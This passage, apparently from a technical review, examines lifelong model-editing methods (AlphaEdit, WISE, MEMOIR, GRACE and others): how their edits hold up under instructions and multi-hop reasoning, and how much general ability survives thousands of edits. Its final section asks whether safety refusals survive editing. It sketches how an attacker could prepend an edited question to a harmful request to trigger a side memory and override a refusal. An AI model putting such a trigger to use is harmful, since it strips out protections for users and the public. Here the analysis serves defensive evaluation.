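R is the largest random shift in the value that leaves the new answer intact at least 90% of the time. An edit should survive the instruction if D is no larger than R. On Qwen2.5-7B, D averaged 26, while R averaged about 93 for a single fact but only 23 when one value had to produce several facts.

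The RoSE method replaces MEMIT's statistics on old keys with the identity matrix, which lowered D to about 17. It also trains each value on eight wordings to increase R. RoSE scored 86.7% on the instruction questions, with almost no loss of locality.

The theory is probably too simple, because the average D was above the average R for MEMIT-Merge, yet three quarters of its answers were right. One possible reason is that R measures random shifts, while an instruction shifts the output in particular directions.

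Liu and colleagues compared RoSE with WISE, GRACE and AlphaEdit on the instruction questions, using sequences of 5 to 40 edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE led through 40 edits and scored 64.9% overall at 40. On Llama-3.1-8B, they claim a lead only up to 20 edits, and RoSE's score fell from 67.3% at 20 edits to 59.2% at 40. They consider RoSE unsuitable for lifelong editing as it stands because it needs all the facts about a subject at once.

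### Reasoning from an edited fact

A model that knows whom a politician married should be able to name the prime minister's spouse once it learns that the politician is the new prime minister. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference on Qwen3-32B in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. Their FictBio dataset contains realistic changes, such as new officials and chief executives, but uses invented people so that the model has no earlier knowledge of them. They edited all the facts together, which avoids the damage that long sequences of edits cause.

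The table gives percent accuracy on FictBio. The model either answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. Multi-hop questions use the edited fact as one step toward a different answer.

| Method | Edited fact, at once | Edited fact, after reasoning | Multi-hop, at once | Multi-hop, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
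| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.5 | 86.5 | 83.5 |

Models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit could almost never use the new fact in a longer inference. Reasoning before answering also made most of them fail on the edited question itself, which is a serious problem for models that normally reason first. These results show that a model can generate the new answer without teacher forcing and still be unable to use the fact.

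Gao and colleagues attribute some of the problems in other benchmarks to implausible edits, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. In one case, a model recalled an edited marriage while reasoning, labelled it fictional and reverted to its pre-edit answer. Implausibility probably does explain some of fine-tuning's failures. On MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, fine-tuning recalled every fact but answered only 23.7% of the multi-hop questions, although some of those questions also required several edited facts. Implausibility can't be the main problem for AlphaEdit, which recalled a smaller share of facts after reasoning on the realistic FictBio (17.5%) than on MQuAKE (35.5%).

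Their own method is a form of fine-tuning. It puts each new fact in a short background story and has the model write questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. A copy of the model then learns to answer these questions without the story by imitating the answers the original model gives with the story. On FictBio this raised multi-hop accuracy to about 94%, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The method also remained effective when the researchers split the edits into five successive batches, but that is far from thousands of updates.

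### What can be said for the editors

Some of these failures may come from how researchers made the edits. Jung and colleagues left the chat format out of their edits to avoid tying the facts to it, and the edits in the QAEdit tests also used bare questions. An operator whose system puts the same instructions around every question could include those instructions when making the edit, which might restore many of GRACE's matches. But an operator can't foresee the instructions that users add.

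Edits to a single fact also hold up better under instructions than edits to several facts about one subject. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the much larger R of single-fact edits, which would help explain why earlier work didn't report the problem. They also see a drawback, because the edited model may favor the new answer so strongly that it gives it whenever the subject comes up.

The results in *The Mirage of Model Editing* also cover only older methods, and the paper presents them as proof that the scoring is flawed, not as a survey of every editor. UltraEdit and RLEdit still had reliability above 70% in the later LocFT-BF tests, which scored free-form answers after 3,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B.

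### Which rankings hold up

Fine-tuning keeps its lead in reliability under stricter scoring. In the 1,000-edit runs of *The Mirage of Model Editing*, FT-M beat WISE under strict scoring in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, though it heavily damaged unrelated answers. LocFT-BF also came first in the free-form tests. ROME and MEMIT fail at one edit per update regardless of the scoring.

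Other rankings change. GRACE goes from nearly perfect on single edits to last. WISE beat ROME on single edits to Llama-2 under the usual scoring, but now falls far behind ROME. AlphaEdit beats GLIME on Qwen2.5-7B with teacher forcing and loses to it with free generation. AlphaEdit stays ahead of WISE in three of Jung and colleagues' four comparisons but falls behind on MQuAKE with Qwen2.5-7B. UltraEdit led AlphaEdit on ZsRE but fell slightly behind when a language model graded the written answers. Neither the QAEdit tests nor the GLIME tests included MEMOIR, HoReN or StableEdit, so they can't show where those methods would rank.

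## How much general ability survives thousands of edits

A model can give the new answer to every edited question and still lose the ability to do arithmetic, follow an argument or write a program. In Suresh and Hariharan's test of AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B lost almost all of this general ability after 10,000 edits. Some older editing methods ruined a model within a hundred edits.

### Why a locality score can't replace an ability test

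Locality tests check short factual answers, so they can miss damage to other abilities. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama3.2-3B scored 29.6% on ZsRE's locality test, slightly above its 28.2% before editing. In the same study, its F1 score on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions fell from 0.54 to 0.09, about what a model gets by choosing the same letter every time.

Suresh and Hariharan don't state which dataset supplied the edits for the MMLU test. If it was CounterFact, the drop in locality didn't show which model would lose general ability. Locality fell about as much in the model whose MMLU score collapsed (from 87.1% to 66.5%) as in LLaMA3-8B (from 89.5% to 69.0%), whose MMLU score was 0.61 before the edits and 0.62 after them.

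Answer length is one likely reason. Suppose editing lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%, and one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. Accuracy on locality questions with one-step answers would fall by only two percentage points, but the success rate on 50-step solutions would fall from 61% to 22%.

Locality prompts mostly ask for one fact about a named person, place or work. AlphaEdit's preservation set consists of the same kind of fact, so a locality test mainly covers material the method already protects. The edited matrices also process exam questions and programs, which contain many other kinds of input.

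### What the older editors did to Llama-2

The usual baseline comes from Li and colleagues, who made CounterFact edits one at a time and then tested the model on MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and CommonsenseQA. Every prompt included three to eight worked examples.

The cells below show Llama-2-7B's accuracy in percent on MMLU, then GSM8K. Before editing, the model scored 45.9 and 14.4. PMET belongs to the same family of methods as MEMIT.

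| Method | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 27.0 / 4.2 | 0.1 / 1.6 | not reported | not reported |
| MEMIT | 45.7 / 15.1 | 44.3 / 9.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 / 14.5 | 45.9 / 14.1 | 45.6 / 13.8 | 45.7 / 13.2 |
| MEND | 45.9 / 15.1 | 45.8 / 15.3 | 45.8 / 14.9 | 45.7 / 16.0 |

After 10,000 single edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models that Li and colleagues tested responded to any input with an empty string or random characters. Because the MMLU evaluation scored the text that the model wrote, a score of zero reflects a failure to write usable answers, not just lost knowledge. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

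The arithmetic scores fell earlier. After 100 edits with MEMIT, Llama-2-7B had lost only 3% of its MMLU score but nearly a third of its GSM8K score, which fell from about 190 to 130 correct answers out of 1,319. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third. The unedited model correctly gave the total as 366. The edited model worked out the third month's 126 downloads and gave that as the total.

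Li and colleagues' scores don't fit well with their conclusion that editing harms all abilities about equally. They tested both base models partway through the decline, after 50 edits with ROME and after 100 with MEMIT. In all four cases, the GSM8K score fell by a larger percentage than the scores on the other three benchmarks. On Mistral-7B, 100 edits with MEMIT cut the MMLU score by 61% and the GSM8K score by 96%.

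The results also depend heavily on the model. PMET left Llama-2-7B nearly intact after 1,000 edits, but Mistral-7B scored zero on all four benchmarks after 20 PMET edits. Testing a method on one model therefore can't show how many edits it can make to other models without damaging them.

### Problems in the baseline

The same study reports that GRACE degraded Llama-2-7B almost as quickly as ROME did. The model's MMLU score was 42.7% after 10 edits, 24.0% after 50 and zero after 100. GRACE leaves the weights frozen, so this could happen only if nearly every exam prompt fell within the radius of some codebook entry. A very badly chosen radius might cause that, but the GRACE scores have other problems.

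GRACE's GSM8K score after 20 edits is 88.6%, compared with 14.4% for the unedited model. Nothing in GRACE could make Llama-2-7B that good at arithmetic, and the intended figure may have been 8.86%. If so, 11 of GRACE's 12 nonzero scores end in the same two digits as ROME's score on the same benchmark after the same number of edits. Two unrelated scores would share their last two digits about once in a hundred times. The cause is unknown, but these scores shouldn't count as evidence about GRACE.

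Other entries look doubtful too. MEMIT's scores on Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B are identical in all 12 entries. The chat version of Llama-2-7B falls from 20.3% to 15.3% on GSM8K after a single ROME edit, and 15.3% is also the base model's score after one edit. Most of the chat model's other ROME scores are also nearly the same as the base model's.

Li and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly than base models. MEMIT's scores on Llama-2 support this, but Mistral's chat version scored zero on MMLU after 100 MEMIT edits, when the base version still scored 24.6%.

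They also argue that larger models suffer less, but size had no consistent effect on Pythia models after 10 edits with ROME. On MMLU, the two smallest versions scored zero, Pythia-1B scored 25.5%, Pythia-2.8B scored 22.7%, and the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions scored below 3%.

MEND's steady scores have a different weakness, which is that the study doesn't report whether the edits worked. An editor can preserve general ability by changing almost nothing, as UltraEdit did without its normalization. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B with MEND, reliability on ZsRE was 0.9%, far below the unedited model's 37.0%, so the edits had badly damaged the model. The two tests used different models, and Fang and colleagues made twice as many edits. Still, MEND's 45.7% on MMLU isn't evidence of successful lifelong editing unless the model had also learned the 1,000 facts.

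The ROME and MEMIT results are more believable because they agree with the collapses that Gupta and colleagues found on other models, and because each method's scores fall together on all four benchmarks.

### AlphaEdit up to 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues, who designed AlphaEdit, tested LLaMA3-8B on six tasks as the edits accumulated. MMLU was one of them. The other five are easier classification tasks:

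- SST asks whether a film review is positive or negative.
- MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.
- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical.
- RTE and NLI ask whether one sentence follows from another.

In the reported tests, AlphaEdit kept the model's original scores on all six tasks through 3,000 edits, while the other editors' scores were close to zero by 2,000. All the methods edited the same model and were tested on the same tasks, so this is good evidence that AlphaEdit does less damage than the others.

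Adding AlphaEdit's projection to other editors improved their editing scores and also raised their general-ability scores by 43% on average. That gain is hard to interpret, because if an editor has nearly destroyed the model, its score can rise by a large percentage and still be poor.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the projection protects the abilities a model learned from the same text as the preserved facts. As evidence, they recorded the model's internal activations on 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits and plotted them in two dimensions. The activations barely moved under AlphaEdit but shifted clearly under the other methods. But the projection should work best on factual prompts, and a two-dimensional plot can hide changes in the thousands of other dimensions. The task scores are more direct evidence that abilities survive.

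### AlphaEdit from 3,000 to 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the six tasks every 1,000 edits and continued to 10,000. They added BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a description. These are the F1 scores for LLaMA3-8B:

| Task | Unedited | 3,000 edits | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
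| SST | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| MRPC | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| CoLA | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RTE | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| NLI | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| MMLU | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| HellaSwag | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

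The first 3,000 edits did little harm on most tasks, which confirms the original result. By 5,000 edits, the model had lost about a seventh of its MMLU score, nearly a quarter of its BoolQ score and three quarters of its HellaSwag score. Scores on most of the other tasks fell most steeply over the next 2,000 edits.

The number 0.33, which appears dozens of times in the full results, has a simple explanation. Suppose half the answers in a test are "yes" and half are "no", and the model always answers "yes". For the "yes" questions, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so

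F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

If a model answers "yes" to every question on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, its F1 is about 0.67 for "yes" and zero for "no". The average is 0.33, while random guessing would score about 0.50. With four equally common options, always giving the same answer scores 0.10 and guessing scores 0.25.

If Suresh and Hariharan averaged F1 over the possible answers in this way, LLaMA3-8B had probably stopped telling the options apart on MRPC, CoLA, MMLU and HellaSwag by 10,000 edits. The rise on RTE from 0.28 to 0.48 would not be an improvement, because the model started below the score for a constant answer and ended near the score for guessing. RTE therefore can't measure what editing did to the model.

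Suresh and Hariharan cite the largest drops, on MMLU and BoolQ, to suggest that editing most harms abilities that depend on knowledge, but their results don't show this. LLaMA3-8B's score on HellaSwag, which they class with the more stable tests, fell by four fifths. By 10,000 edits, the model scored below guessing on every task where it had scored clearly above guessing before editing.

They also describe the decline as gradual and say that no model dropped abruptly to near zero. This fits LLaMA3-8B's SST score, but the model's BoolQ score fell from 0.61 to 0.15 between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. Llama3.2-3B's MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 within the first 1,000 edits and reached zero by 9,000. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit delays the collapse well past the point where MEMIT fails, but the collapse can still be sudden.

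### Why the most robust models may have had little to lose

Before editing, GPT-J averaged 0.46 over the six original tasks, about the same as guessing on every task. It therefore had little measurable ability to lose, which may be why it looks like the most robust of the four models, with its average falling only to 0.38 after 10,000 edits. GPT2-XL started even lower, at 0.40.

SST was the only one of the six tasks on which GPT-J clearly beat guessing. Its score rose from 0.75 to 0.84 after 1,000 edits, was still 0.77 after 5,000 and ended at 0.55. On BoolQ, GPT-J rose from 0.57 to 0.74 after 3,000 edits, then fell to 0.60. Learning thousands of unrelated facts probably did not make the model better at reading. The edits may have changed how readily it answers "yes", or the test may be noisy. The published tables give no margin of error.

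An average can also hide losses on individual tasks. After 5,000 edits, LLaMA3-8B kept 97% of its mean score over the six tasks (0.64, down from 0.66), but its MMLU score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and its SST score from 0.98 to 0.86, while its CoLA and RTE scores rose. After 1,000 more edits, the mean was 0.50.

### RLSEdit, EngramEdit and the other lifelong methods

Wang and colleagues, who designed RLSEdit, tested it for the same 10,000 edits on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They report that it preserved general ability better than competing methods on GLUE and on harder benchmarks of reasoning and code, including MMLU, GSM8K, and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. These tests are a better choice than AlphaEdit's because one wrong step can spoil a program or a calculation.

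The claim is relative, however. In Suresh and Hariharan's test, after 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B scored about as well on several tasks as a model that always gives the same answer. A method could do much better than that and still lose much of the original model's ability, so the comparison with the unedited model matters most to an operator.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how far the weights moved from their original values and the error on the preservation set. Both stayed lower under RLSEdit than under AlphaEdit or MEMIT throughout the 10,000 edits, as expected, since RLSEdit's formula directly penalizes both. These results help explain how RLSEdit could preserve abilities, but only the task scores can show that it did.

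Cai and colleagues report that EngramEdit kept over 96% of the model's mean F1 after 5,000 edits. EngramEdit edits a separate n-gram memory, which could well spare the rest of the model. But AlphaEdit also kept 97% of LLaMA3-8B's mean after 5,000 edits, shortly before the model broke down. A longer run with separate scores for each task would provide much stronger evidence for EngramEdit.

The scores from the longest runs of UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit measure answers to short factual questions. They show that the models could still produce such answers, rather than the empty strings that Li and colleagues found, but not whether the models could still solve an arithmetic problem or write a program.

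The main results for WISE, MEMOIR and GRACE are also edit scores, not scores on general tasks. These methods keep the original weights frozen, so they can harm general ability only by misrouting prompts, as GRACE did with some of BERT's old cases. If a router sent 5% of exam questions to the side memory and the model got all of those wrong, a score of 60% would fall to about 57%.

That makes general ability easier to predict for these methods than for weight editing. An operator could run a benchmark once and count how many prompts trigger the codebook or side memory. Near-perfect locality on ZsRE can't replace this count, because a worked arithmetic problem is very different from a ZsRE question. It might be easier to distinguish from the edits, or it might fall within a badly chosen threshold and trigger one of them.

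### Comparing results across papers

Suresh and Hariharan ran the AlphaEdit tests below, and the six-task figures are averages of their published F1 scores. Li and colleagues ran the other tests and measured accuracy.

| Method | Model | Edits | Batch size | Benchmark | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA3-8B | 5,000 | 100 | Six tasks, mean F1 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA3-8B | 10,000 | 100 | Six tasks, mean F1 | 0.66 → 0.34 |
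| AlphaEdit | Llama3.2-3B | 1,000 | 100 | Six tasks, mean F1 | 0.51 → 0.30 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 10,000 | 100 | Six tasks, mean F1 | 0.46 → 0.38 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 10,000 | 100 | Six tasks, mean F1 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 1 | MMLU, accuracy | 21.0% → 21.0% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 500 | 1 | MMLU, accuracy | 62.3% → 0% |
| PMET | Mistral-7B | 20 | 1 | MMLU, accuracy | 62.3% → 0% |
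| MEND | GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 1 | MMLU, accuracy | 21.0% → 21.0% |

Comparisons within one study are mostly sound because the prompts and scoring stay the same. For example, we can safely conclude that AlphaEdit damaged Llama3.2-3B much sooner than it damaged LLaMA3-8B, and that PMET broke Mistral-7B with fewer edits than MEMIT did.

Comparisons between studies are much weaker. Both studies tested an unedited GPT2-XL on MMLU, and it scored 21.0% in one and 0.17 in the other. Li and colleagues put five worked examples before each question and counted correct answers, while Suresh and Hariharan used no examples and computed F1. Editing didn't cause this gap, so it might not be the cause of a similar gap between two editing methods tested in different papers.

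The two studies also used different batch sizes. AlphaEdit made its 10,000 edits in 100 updates, the same number MEMIT used for its first 100 edits in the older study. Part of AlphaEdit's apparent advantage over the older results could therefore come from its larger batches. Fang and colleagues' own comparison avoids this problem because they report a batch size of 100 for their sequential tests.

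MMLU couldn't reveal any loss of knowledge in GPT2-XL, because the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing even before editing. With MEMIT, its MMLU score stayed at 21.0%. Its BBH score fell by half, from 3.8% to 1.9%, but both figures are too low to mean much.

### Harder tasks and larger models

Five of the six tasks in the AlphaEdit tests require the model to choose between a few labels. A model can often judge a film review from a few strongly worded phrases, even if editing has damaged its understanding of the rest. This may be why LLaMA3-8B still scored 0.86 on SST after 5,000 edits, when its HellaSwag score was already close to what it would get by always giving the same answer. Stable scores on easy tasks show that the model can still read and reply, which early editing methods couldn't guarantee, but not that it can reason.

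Step-by-step reasoning and code are better tests because they give small errors more chances to matter. In the older study, arithmetic scores usually fell before exam scores did, which fits this explanation. Testing prompts without worked examples also leaves a gap. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that asking the edited model to reason step by step might recover some of the lost ability. It might also make the loss worse, because each extra step uses the damaged weights. Their results don't show which is more likely.

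Long text raises a similar problem. Fang and colleagues describe LEME, a benchmark that checks longer passages written by edited models for factual drift and contradictions. Short-answer scores did not predict how models did on it. Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent text from LLaMA3-8B after 2,000 edits, when it still scored 0.94 on SST and 0.62 on MMLU. The cause of the incoherence is unknown, so it is unclear whether the model was still in good condition.

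All the detailed scores here come from open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and many of them were weak to begin with. Before editing, GPT2-XL solved 1.4% of the GSM8K problems, and every Pythia model scored within a few points of guessing on MMLU. Tests on such models can detect total collapse, but they can't show whether editing damages skills the models lacked from the start.

The results don't support a forecast for larger models either. AlphaEdit lasted much longer on LLaMA3-8B than on Llama3.2-3B, but the difference may come from the settings rather than the models' sizes. AlphaEdit's designers chose the settings for the larger model, while Suresh and Hariharan derived their own for the smaller one from a general rule about which layers to edit. With their settings, 97.5% of the CounterFact edits to Llama3.2-3B succeeded, so the edit scores showed no sign of a problem.

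## Which safety behaviors the method papers test

The papers that introduced WISE, MEMOIR and AlphaEdit don't test whether a model's refusals survive editing. An edited model could keep its scores on MMLU and GSM8K and still start helping with requests it used to refuse. This matters more when a method preserves general ability well, because a collapsed model can't give useful help with anything harmful. Each method's design gives some reason to expect refusals to survive, but that reasoning includes at least one step that the paper doesn't check.

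### The count in three papers

The papers on WISE (Wang and colleagues) and MEMOIR (a separate team, also Wang and colleagues) report no safety tests, and the datasets and tasks listed in the AlphaEdit paper (Fang and colleagues) don't include any either. Such a test might count how many harmful requests a model refuses, or try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. It might also measure toxic or biased text, or use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods.

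| Method | Data for the edits | Unrelated inputs | General-ability tasks | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | ZsRE, SelfCheckGPT, Temporal | Trivia questions, web text | None | None |
| MEMOIR | ZsRE, SelfCheckGPT, Temporal, RippleEdits | Trivia questions, web text, other facts about the edited subject | None | None |
| AlphaEdit | CounterFact, ZsRE, KnowEdit, LEME, MQuAKE | Trivia questions, facts about similar subjects | Six, including MMLU | None listed |

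The biography corrections in the GRACE experiments come from SelfCheckGPT. The Temporal edits give GPT-J information about people and things that became prominent after 2019. Each edit uses a paragraph written by GPT-4, and the test checks whether the model then assigns high probability to the real Wikipedia text on the same subject. One of these texts describes the National Basketball Association commissioner banning a team owner in a controversy over racism. The test measures how well the model predicts that passage, not whether it would write something racist.

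The count covers only these three papers. The main results for GRACE, RLSEdit, RLEdit, UltraEdit, StableEdit, GLIME and EngramEdit also concern factual edits and general ability, but those papers may include safety tests elsewhere. Suresh and Hariharan included a refusal test, XSTest, when they reran AlphaEdit, but their paper doesn't propose a method.

### Hallucination tests measure accuracy

Two of the three papers test the correction of hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In an example from the MEMOIR paper, GPT-3 had written that the goalkeeper Bill Brown was best known for his years at Celtic. The edit trains the model to continue with a sentence from Wikipedia about the start of his career at Dundee. The score is the model's perplexity on the corrected sentence, which measures how well the model predicts that sentence, although correcting hallucinations can sound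 like a safety test.

After 600 such edits to LLaMA-3, one at a time, MEMOIR had a perplexity of 1.25 and WISE 3.20. AlphaEdit's perplexity rose from 6.0 after 100 edits to about 8,500 after 600. These scores measure how well the models reproduce corrected text, but they don't show whether a model would refuse a request to write a defamatory biography.

### Safety as a motive

All three papers mention safety or harm. Wang and colleagues open the MEMOIR paper by noting that language models can perpetuate biases, and conclude that their method is a practical tool for improving the "factual accuracy and safety of deployed language models". Their tests support the accuracy claim. More accurate answers could well make a model safer, for example when users ask about medicines, but none of their datasets measures bias or harm.

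The WISE paper also lists bias among the errors that editing might correct. In a section on wider effects, Wang and colleagues warn that malicious users could edit a model to spread hate, and note that an operator can discard WISE's side memory if its edits prove harmful. This would also restore the original model's refusals, but someone would have to notice the harm first.

Fang and colleagues urge researchers to validate edits and oversee their use, since editing could introduce false or harmful information. They also suggest that null-space projection could one day improve a model's safety without degrading its other abilities. They don't test this idea, and adding safety through edits is a separate question from whether a model's refusals survive thousands of edits on topics such as sports and prime ministers.

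### How often would a harmful request trigger the memory?

The argument that refusals survive editing is strongest for GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR, because the model responds exactly as it did before editing whenever the codebook or side memory stays inactive. How often harmful requests activate the memory has not been measured. The WISE and MEMOIR papers report activation only on factual questions and ordinary text.

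After 1,000 ZsRE edits with WISE, nearly every unrelated question had a score r below 10. In the biography test, the unrelated inputs were passages of web text, and nearly all of them scored below 20. WISE's training targets are below 5 for unrelated prompts and above 20 for edited ones, so the margin was much smaller for web text. Locality in the biography test was still 0.99 on LLaMA-2-7B but fell to 0.93 on Mistral-7B. The difference in scores between trivia questions and web text suggests that results on trivia may not carry over to harmful requests, which resemble neither.

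Routers can also fail to leave unrelated inputs alone. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DEFER, a version of SERAC, had a locality of 0.12 after 600 biography edits to LLaMA-2-7B, meaning it changed the model's output on most of the unrelated web text. Refusals can't be expected to survive such changes reliably.

On LLaMA-3, MEMOIR's threshold of 40% overlap is well above the 29% that two unrelated masks share by chance. Random overlap varies by less than one percentage point, so even the highest overlap among 15,000 random matches would be only about 31%. A harmful request should therefore activate the memory only if it resembles an edit in the features that MEMOIR compares. The margin is narrower on LLaMA-2-7B, where chance overlap is 37% and the threshold is 46%.

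The chat format could create such a resemblance. MEMOIR averages activations over the whole prompt, and a deployed model usually receives the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before every request. Suppose a 100-token system prompt comes before both a 12-token edited question and a 20-token harmful request. Those 100 tokens have the same activations in both cases, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. They make up 89% of the average for the edited question and 83% of the average for the harmful request, so the two masks could overlap heavily.

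MEMOIR subtracts the average for 100 unrelated ZsRE questions, which would remove most of the shared part if those questions had the same system prompt. If they didn't, the memory might activate on nearly everything, and an operator would probably notice because ordinary requests would go wrong too. If the operator instead made the edits without a system prompt, the masks would tend not to match, which would protect refusals but lose the edits. These are inferences from the design, and ZsRE's short standalone questions can't test them.

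GRACE seems the least likely to interfere, partly because its edits generalize poorly, which is its main weakness. In an appendix to the WISE paper, Wang and colleagues made 15 edits to LLaMA-2-7B with GRACE and tried starting radii from 1 to 500. Every setting ended with high locality and poor generalization. If rewording an edited prompt is enough to prevent a match in the codebook, a request for malware is unlikely to match that edit. But GRACE uses the activation at the last token, and in a chat model every prompt ends with the same marker opening the model's turn. This might bring the activations for different requests closer together than they are for bare questions.

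Harmful requests that mention an edited subject are a more obvious risk. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport, a request for a threatening letter to Michael Jordan contains the same name as the edited prompt. GRACE and WISE probably applied edits to other questions about the same subject in the RippleEdits test, so they might also apply the edit to this request. EngramEdit has a similar weakness because it looks up its edited vectors by the words in the prompt. An attacker who can guess an edit could also deliberately activate the memory by pasting the edited question in front of a harmful request.

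After a false activation, the model might answer "baseball", refuse anyway, or comply, and it is hard to predict which. A test that counts missing refusal phrases would score "baseball" and compliance the same, although only compliance is harmful. It would be simpler to run a few hundred harmful requests and record how many activate the memory. If none did, the model's answers to those requests could not have changed, and no one would need to judge them.

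### What a sample of Wikipedia facts can protect

AlphaEdit changes the weights for every prompt, so it needs a different argument. The argument has three steps:

- The edits leave the layer's outputs for the preserved keys unchanged. The projector ensures this approximately.
- The keys that a harmful request produces are combinations of the preserved keys. This would have to be true at every token and in each of the edited layers. The paper has no test of it.
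- If both are true, each edited layer treats the request as before, and so does the rest of the model. This follows from the first two steps.

The second step is doubtful. The preserved keys come from a sample of Wikipedia facts, yet AlphaEdit's CounterFact locality on LLaMA3-8B still fell by more than 20 points, so even facts about similar subjects weren't fully protected. Harmful requests differ more from the sample than those facts do. Wikipedia has articles on poisons and explosives, so the sample may cover some of the topics, but it doesn't include someone asking for help with a poisoning or the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's.

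Fang and colleagues suggest that the projection also protects abilities learned from the same text as the preserved facts. Even if it does, that gives no reason to expect refusals to survive, because developers usually teach refusal later, with example conversations. In the worst case, an edited model could retain information about poisons but no longer refuse to share it.

Each AlphaEdit edit might have almost no effect on how the model handles harmful requests, since a fact about a footballer may have little in common with a request for malware. But thousands of these small effects could add up if they mostly point the same way, and AlphaEdit's tests don't show whether that happens.

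Anyone with the projector P could check part of this before making a single edit. For a key k′ from a harmful request, the exposed share is

‖Pk′‖² / ‖k′‖²

AlphaEdit protects the key when the value is near zero and hardly protects it when the value is near one. Comparing the values for harmful requests and ordinary factual prompts would show whether the Wikipedia sample covers refusals about as well as facts. If it doesn't, an operator could add harmful requests and the model's refusals to the preservation set. Each added key removes at most one free direction, so adding a thousand would still leave room for edits if the null space is large.

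RLSEdit uses the same kind of preservation set, but its penalty on the distance between the edited matrix W and the original W₀ doesn't depend on the sample. At W₀ both of its penalties are zero, so the objective equals G², the sum of the squared gaps for all the edits. The matrix that RLSEdit chooses can't have a higher objective than that, so

‖W − W₀‖ ≤ G / λ

The output for any key k′, including one from a harmful request, therefore moves by at most (G / λ)‖k′‖. This is only a weak reason to expect some protection for refusals, because G grows as edits accumulate and nobody knows how large a shift a refusal can withstand. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLSEdit sets λ to zero, which removes the limit.

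### What learned editors practice preserving

Learned editors such as MEND and RLEdit have no preserved keys, but their training includes unrelated prompts as examples of what to leave unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of MEND with WISE, the training set had 163,196 ZsRE records, each with an unrelated trivia question. An editor trained this way learns to preserve answers to trivia questions.

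Such training could protect refusals indirectly if it teaches the editor to make small, precise changes. But it penalizes the editor for weakening a refusal only if its examples include refusals. Adding harmful requests to the unrelated prompts would be a simple change, provided the original model refuses them.

UltraEdit and StableEdit don't use preservation examples, so nothing specifically keeps their updates from changing refusals. GLIME comes closest to protecting conversational behavior, because it trains the model to prefer the better of two replies to ordinary chat requests. Its effect on refusals depends on whether those requests include any that the model should decline.

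Factual edits could also weaken refusals more generally. Every edit in these datasets trains the model to answer a question directly. UltraEdit seems to have taught models the style of its benchmark's answers. If thousands of edits teach a model to answer everything with a short phrase, it might also answer questions it should refuse. This is a guess, and the effect may be negligible for short factual edits.

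### Few edited layers

A counter-argument is that editing changes only a small part of the model. WISE and MEMOIR add their memory to one feed-forward layer, and AlphaEdit changes one matrix in each of five layers of LLaMA3-8B. None of them changes the attention weights. If recognizing and refusing harmful requests depends on other parts of the model, editing leaves most of that mechanism intact.

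The argument has some merit, but the number of edited layers isn't a good measure of how far a change can spread. AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8 of LLaMA3-8B. The output of those layers feeds into the 23 layers after them, so an intact refusal mechanism could still receive distorted input. MEMIT edits the same five layers, and it collapsed after 1,000 single edits in the MEMOIR paper's tests, which shows that damage to those layers can spoil the whole model's output.

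MEMOIR and WISE apply their edits at layer 27, near the end of the model, by which point it may already have recognized a request as harmful. But their high reliability shows that a change at that layer is enough to replace one answer with another, so a memory that activates by mistake might also override a refusal. The late position therefore offers little protection beyond what the router provides.

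The three papers contain no direct evidence for either side of this argument. Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit barely moved the model's internal activations, but they measured this only on factual prompts. Repeating the measurement on requests that the original model refuses would directly test whether the signal behind a refusal changes.

### Why the tests are missing

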